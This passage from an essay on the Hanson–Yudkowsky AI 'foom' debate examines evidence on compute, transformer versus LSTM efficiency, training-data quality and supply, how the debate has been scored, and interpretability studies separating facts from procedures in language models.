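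The figures bear on Yudkowsky's guess that a desktop computer could hold a human-level mind. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ operations. A computer performing a hundred billion operations a second, roughly a fast desktop processor of 2008, would need about 180,000 years to do that. Running the trained model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, so the same computer could produce a token every second or two if it had enough memory. Chinchilla was far from a human-level mind, and a better design might learn with much less computation. But with the methods that have worked so far, training a model takes far more computation than running it.

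### Changing the architecture

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the gains from better designs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes on web text and calculated how many times more compute an LSTM needed to match a transformer's loss.

The transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly poor loss and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The estimated advantage was about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017, the year the transformer appeared. Extending the trend to 2023 gave 352 times, even for an early transformer trained according to Kaplan and colleagues' advice.

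Gundlach and colleagues also removed later improvements to the transformer, such as better activation functions and ways of marking each token's position. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the savings did not grow with scale. In total, they estimated that algorithms became 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Two changes, the transformer and Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and training text, accounted for 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

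The transformer looks more like one of Yudkowsky's few deep insights than one of Hanson's many small improvements. It gives less support to the idea that such an insight would let a small team get far ahead, because its advantage was modest on small computers and became huge only for those who could afford a lot of hardware. Google's researchers also published the design, and competitors adopted it.

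The largest figures are shaky, however, because they are extrapolated from networks with at most 29 million parameters. *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, accepts that some designs benefit more from scale but objects to "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude of compute. Over that range, a small error in the LSTMs' measured trend would become a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested errors of up to 25% in the difference between the two trends and found that the same two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

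Differences in tuning also complicate the comparison. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers well and very little time doing the same for LSTMs, so Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), careful tuning raised an ordinary transformer with 8 billion parameters 2.5 points above Nvidia's version, which had the same training data and budget. Among models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, differences between designs could almost disappear once every model was well tuned.

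### Changing the text

Other researchers have kept the network and compute the same and changed only the training text. For *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) collected 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They also provided a standard training recipe so that anyone could test a way of choosing text from this collection.

Their own method extracted the text from each page, discarded spam and removed duplicates. A simple classifier then scored each remaining document by how closely it resembled two kinds of example: questions or instructions with good answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. They kept the highest-scoring 10%.

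Li and colleagues compared this collection with FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter design on about 280 billion tokens from each. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3% on MMLU, and the one trained on the new collection scored 50.8%. With half as many tokens, the new collection still produced 38.3%, so on this exam the better text more than made up for halving the compute. They also removed passages that overlapped with the exam questions and retrained the model. Its score did not fall, so leaked answers are an unlikely explanation.

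Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality had limited value for selecting text. Adding sources with a good reputation, such as Wikipedia and books, improved weaker collections but made their best one slightly worse. This counts somewhat against Lenat's approach, in which experts decided what a machine should know, although the classifier still learned from examples that people had liked.

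Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, extended the comparison to nine collections and networks of four sizes, all of the same design. The differences between collections grew as the networks got larger. For the networks with 1.7 billion parameters, increasing the FineWeb-Edu text from 300 billion tokens to a trillion raised the average score on 11 tests from 0.57 to 0.60. Switching to Nemotron-CC-HQ, a better-filtered collection, also with a trillion tokens, raised it to 0.67 without extra training compute.

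The MixtureVitae collection ranked near the bottom with the smallest network but came close to FineWeb-Edu with the largest. It contains a lot of mathematics, code and instructions, much of it machine-generated. Its success came almost entirely from two tests, MMLU and a commonsense quiz, that seem to favour this kind of text. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu scored 0.64 and MixtureVitae 0.59. A collection can therefore rank higher because its text is more like the tests.

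Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, makes the same point by comparing Qwen3 with the older Llama 2. Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. He suspects that Llama 2 would be better at answering questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that.

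Training text and architecture also seem to have somewhat different effects. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) examined how a model's loss on one body of text relates to its loss on other texts and tasks. The training text largely determined that relationship, and replacing a transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, usually changed it little. They recommend choosing text based on what a model should be able to do, and an architecture based on how efficiently it trains.

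### Changing both

Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Sutton, combined the two kinds of experiment with his co-author Han in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data* (2026). They took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. A recipe includes the network's layout, the training algorithm and settings such as the learning rate. At the largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, newer text helped as much as multiplying compute by 12, and newer recipes helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a better recipe did not need a particular text collection to be useful.

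This seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, but the two studies mostly measured different things. Every recipe Patel and Han tried used a transformer, so their comparison left out the largest change in design, the move to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss and ran no experiments on text, while Patel and Han measured scores on fairly easy question-answering tests. Both studies found only modest savings from changes to the transformer itself, so they roughly agree where they overlap.

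Patel and Han are cautious about their result. Filtering out low-quality text may help small networks more than large ones, because small networks have little capacity to waste on it. Many design improvements also made very large networks stable enough to train, a benefit that an experiment on small networks doesn't measure. Networks trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes medical papers, patents and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on an older set of popular web pages, probably because the tests covered little of the Pile's content.

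The factor of 12 measures how much it helps to choose training data well, not the value of human knowledge. Most of the collections were selected from the same Common Crawl, so the newer ones improved mainly by leaving things out. Hanson argued that an AI needs the knowledge people have accumulated, and all of these models, good and bad, started with an enormous amount of it. The choice of data also depends partly on algorithms, so it is hard to attribute the gain wholly to content.

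### How much text is left

Choosing better text can't produce gains forever, because the supply is limited. Li and colleagues' pool of 240 trillion tokens covers all of Common Crawl from before 2023, including duplicates and spam. Their filtered collection contains 3.8 trillion. By Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, that is about enough to train a network with 175 billion parameters in one pass. A network with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, nearly the whole unfiltered pool.

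These figures don't count all human writing, since they leave out newer pages, private documents and most books. Developers can train on the same text repeatedly, but Patel and Han say that dozens of passes over a small, excellent collection work less well than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. Large models may therefore need to train on text that is best left out of a small model's training data.

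Synthetic data, text written by AI models, could extend the supply. One use is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had learned from human writing. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to pass on existing knowledge, but another model has to learn that knowledge first.

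Synthetic text can add something new when a reliable check exists. A program checked AlphaProof's generated proofs, and running code can show whether it works. History and common sense have no such checker, so a model's errors can pass into the text it writes for the next model. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text can enlarge a general collection without making the resulting model worse. If it can't, they expected the main source of progress in pretraining to stall, but they had no particular reason to think it can't. They also noted that many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

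## How the debate has been scored, and whether the distinction survives

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky made predictions in terms of controlled comparisons, such as a transformer against an LSTM. Readers have therefore had to score the debate by going back to what the two men wrote and judging whose expectations better fit later events. The most detailed attempt is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023. The reviewer went through about 700 pages looking for predictions that could already be checked against strong evidence. For each one, the reviewer asked whether a believer in Hanson's view or in Yudkowsky's would have been more surprised by what happened.

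| Question | What each man expected | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was Cyc promising? | Hanson thought so, Yudkowsky did not | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI come before computer emulations of scanned human brains? | Yudkowsky expected AI first, Hanson thought emulations slightly more likely | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Would AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson expected it as designs converged, Yudkowsky doubted it | Hanson |
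| Would an improvement to one AI help others? | Hanson expected it, Yudkowsky mostly did not | Hanson |
| Would progress depend on a lot of computation? | Hanson stressed hardware, Yudkowsky stressed algorithms | Hanson |
| Does an AI need accumulated human content? | Hanson thought it vital, Yudkowsky thought a good design could skip much of it | Hard to call |
| Would progress take a few large insights or many small ones? | Yudkowsky expected a few, Hanson many | Hard to call |
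| Would simple designs work across many subjects? | Yudkowsky later said he had predicted something like this | Hard to call |

The verdict on convergence rests on Hanson's argument from the history of technology that new inventions first appear in a wide variety of styles, as cars did when some were steam-powered, and later settle on one. Yudkowsky expected the variety in AI to last, based on the incompatible designs presented at AI conferences. Most leading systems now use transformers.

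The reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead, or level if Cyc counts for a lot. That ranking is fragile. The reviewer admitted that the question about sharing improvements mirrors the one about sharing knowledge, and counting them as one question turns Hanson's three-to-two lead among the clear cases into a tie.

### What scoring can show

Surprise can be measured exactly when people give probabilities. If Hanson had given an event a 60% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 20%, its occurrence would triple the odds in favour of Hanson's view. They gave no probabilities for most of these claims, so the reviewer had to estimate how likely each man would have thought the outcome. Where the claims were vague, sympathetic and hostile readers can reach opposite estimates from the same paragraph.

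A LessWrong member who later looked at the review was harsher. The member wrote that forecasters predict the future accurately, while astrologers write things that people later read as correct predictions. If readers still argue after the event about whether a prediction came true, it may have been astrology.

Scoring works better for claims that would have led somebody to act. An investor who trusted Hanson about Cyc would probably have lost money, and a laboratory that trusted Yudkowsky about hardware would have bought far too few computers. Those two verdicts have held up well, though some readers disputed the one about hardware. One argued that sending the 2017 transformer paper back to 2008 would have helped more than sending modern chips, because researchers spent most of their time deciding which experiments to try and writing the code. The reviewer replied that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition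 network usually credited with starting the deep learning boom, had combined existing techniques and run them on graphics chips. Measurements by Gundlach and colleagues suggest a problem with the reader's argument, because the transformer's advantage over older networks was modest at small scale. Researchers in 2008 might have tried it on their own machines and seen little reason for excitement.

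### Who gets credit for human content

The reviewer counted AlphaGo Zero as some evidence for Yudkowsky on human content, but thought language models were more important evidence for Hanson. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information and far more complicated situations than Go, had needed to start by learning from human games. Developers trained language models on a large part of what people have written, and worried about the right mix of code, scientific papers and foreign languages. Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model listed 18 people for work on data, more than it listed for architecture. Still, the reviewer concluded that neither man had been clear enough to claim he was right on this point.

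One commenter sided with Hanson, arguing that the systems causing the excitement in 2023 relied heavily on imitating human experts and mostly made no new knowledge themselves. The claim about new knowledge is out of date. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The claim about imitation still holds, since a model can discover something new after learning its mathematics from people. The same commenter credited Yudkowsky with expecting very general designs, and Hanson with recognizing the importance of computing power and huge investment.

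Another commenter thought the reviewer had been far too kind to Hanson. The commenter argued that Hanson admired Cyc because he believed intelligence would need custom engineering for many different skills, and that deep learning should have failed if he was right. That goes too far, because by 2011 Hanson was crediting recent successes to cheaper hardware running old methods. But he also wrote that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. Anyone who took that seriously would not have expected one network, trained only to predict text, to learn translation, programming and school chemistry without separate engineering for each.

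The two comments don't really conflict, because an AI can need an enormous amount of human knowledge without needing people to sort it into skills first.

The argument about insights has a similar problem. The reviewer leaned towards Hanson, partly because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. A commenter objected that the transformer's main idea was very simple and that GPT-4 seemed to differ from GPT-3 mainly in computation and the engineering needed to use it. Another reply split the question into parts, including whether many different people make the improvements, which would favour Hanson, and whether the final design is elegant, which would favour Yudkowsky.

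### Whether knowledge comes in pieces

Hanson had called content "modular", so it matters whether people can move a piece of knowledge from one system to another. A Cyc axiom can move to any database that uses the same format. The reviewer thought sharing was fairly easy with neural networks too. If two people adapt the same image generator in different ways, they can combine the results by averaging the parameters.

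Several commenters disagreed, pointing out that laboratories usually train each new language model from scratch, and that averaging works only when the networks started from the same parameters and shared the early part of their training. One doubted that anyone could easily move a single fact from one transformer to another. Others mentioned distillation and methods for joining a language model to a separately trained vision model.

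One of the simplest ways to pass knowledge between unrelated language models is to train one on text written by the other. This supports Hanson's expectation that rivals would learn from one another, but it looks more like teaching than like plugging in a module.

### What each man said later

Yudkowsky has said that later events supported him more than Hanson. In a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he argued that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist", because Hanson expected AI to need training in many separate subjects. Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars. In his view, GPT-3 had a simpler design and generalised more widely than even he had argued for.

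The reviewer searched the collected debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find this argument. The nearest passage is a prediction that an AI able to do biology research as well as a person would also be able to learn many other jobs. Yudkowsky compared an AI with only one such skill to a world economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. This prediction is about breadth, and a very complicated system could also be broad. His belief in a few deep insights doesn't settle the matter either, because, as the reviewer noted, rockets are complicated even though steering one may take only a few insights.

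Yudkowsky's remark is also a concession, because if GPT-3 was simpler and more general than he had argued, his own forecast erred in the same direction as Hanson's, although not as far. He conceded less about computation, telling Ngo that recent results had needed so much of it because of "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". No success with a large AI could disprove this claim, although a small, cheap one of human ability would confirm it.

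Hanson returned to the subject in March 2023 in *AI risk, again* (Hanson, 2023), after ChatGPT had "spooked a great many". He used language models as evidence against foom, writing that the new chatbots were "especially unlike the systems of concern here", which improve themselves. He accepted that the rise of humans, farming and industry had each probably come from a single underlying innovation. But he argued that these were the three biggest innovations in history, and that large parts of the world had grown together each time.

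That concession allows for one idea to transform everything, as long as no single project keeps the benefit, which is interesting given his older view that powerful insights are rare. The transformer spread from Google to its competitors, which fits the concession quite well.

### Facts and procedures in the same weights

Cyc kept its knowledge in a database and its reasoning in a separate inference program. A language model does not separate the two. Training adjusts the same parameters whether the next token depends on a fact, such as the capital of France, or on a procedure, such as subtraction. One could therefore argue that the distinction between content and architecture no longer holds.

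If facts and procedures were completely mixed, a model would probably learn both from the same sort of document, and damaging one would damage the other. Researchers have tested both predictions.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied where a model's answers come from. They used two models that Cohere had trained on the same data, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations.

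The direct way to measure a document's effect is to train the model again without it, which nobody can afford to do millions of times. Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect with an influence function:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here ∇L measures how the model's loss on the document changes as each parameter changes. H is the curvature of the overall training loss, and its inverse converts ∇L into an estimate of how the trained parameters would shift if the document counted slightly more. ∇f measures how the log-probability of the model's answer changes with the parameters. A positive result means the document makes the answer more likely. H is far too large to calculate exactly for a model of this size, so the team approximated it.

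They scored 5 million documents for their influence on the models' answers to each question. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the team found documents among the 5 million that contained the answer to a step but ranked outside the top 500.

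The documents that influenced reasoning tended to show how to do the task. One was a short JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line. Documents showing how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematics, reached the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, while for most factual questions the documents differed from one question to the next.

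The sample held only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training text, so rare documents outside it might contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues thought this unlikely for problems as simple as subtracting and multiplying small numbers. They also studied only mathematics and ignored the later fine-tuning that taught the models to follow instructions. In the larger model, the top documents accounted for a bigger share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones, which is hard to fit with a simple account of reasoning as general procedures. The team suggested that a model may need to see a fact many times before memorising it.

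Training data can teach procedures without containing any facts about the world. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments with sequences generated by explicit algorithms, in which different kinds of sequence improved different reasoning skills.

### Removing knowledge from a trained model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, tried to damage a model's memory to see what other abilities it would lose (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025). They used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, whose training text is public.

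Their method also uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move in a given direction. A direction that the network uses to recite one passage matters a lot for that passage and very little for anything else, so its average curvature over many texts is low. A direction that the network uses for many kinds of text has a higher average. The team split the weight matrices in three of the model's later layers into components and ranked these by average curvature. They kept the highest-ranked components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. They used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit, but not to rank the components.

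| Task | Share of original score kept |
| --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit nearly eliminated recitation, removed some factual knowledge and barely affected logical reasoning. The model retained common facts better than rare ones. Its accuracy hardly changed on countries' largest cities but fell by 78% on companies' chief executives.

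Mathematics does not fit the division neatly, because the edit harmed it more than factual recall. In one problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorised many sums or whether exact calculation depends on a few specialised directions that other tasks rarely use. They also warned that erased passages may come back after more training, and the edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

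*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives another reason for caution about curvature, though it measured how the loss changes with the image instead of with the parameters. In its experiment on image generators, curvature helped to show when a model had started memorising its training set, but not how many copies of a particular image the set contained.

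Ruis and colleagues found little sign of retrieval in arithmetic, while Merullo and colleagues found that arithmetic resembles memorised text. These findings may be compatible, because the two groups studied different models and asked different questions. A network could learn a general method from thousands of worked examples and still carry it out with parameters that few other tasks use.

Knowledge and skill are therefore partly separable in a trained model, but this division differs from the one debated in 2008. The models learned how to calculate slopes from training on text, just as they learned the height of Everest, and nobody at Cohere designed a part of the network for it. Hanson could call the method content, because it is one of many small things that people had worked out and written down. Yudkowsky could call it architecture in his broad sense if it was general enough to help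 the system learn other things. Finding where the method is stored in the parameters would not settle which of them was right.

Engineers still design the network's layout and training algorithm, while the training text comes mostly from people who had no AI in mind. Researchers can change the design or the text while keeping the other fixed. But Cyc's separation of facts from reasoning no longer holds. Hanson's broad sense of content fits language models better, because it included routines and strategies as well as facts. His word "modular" fits them less well, because a single edit damaged both arithmetic and recall of chief executives' names.
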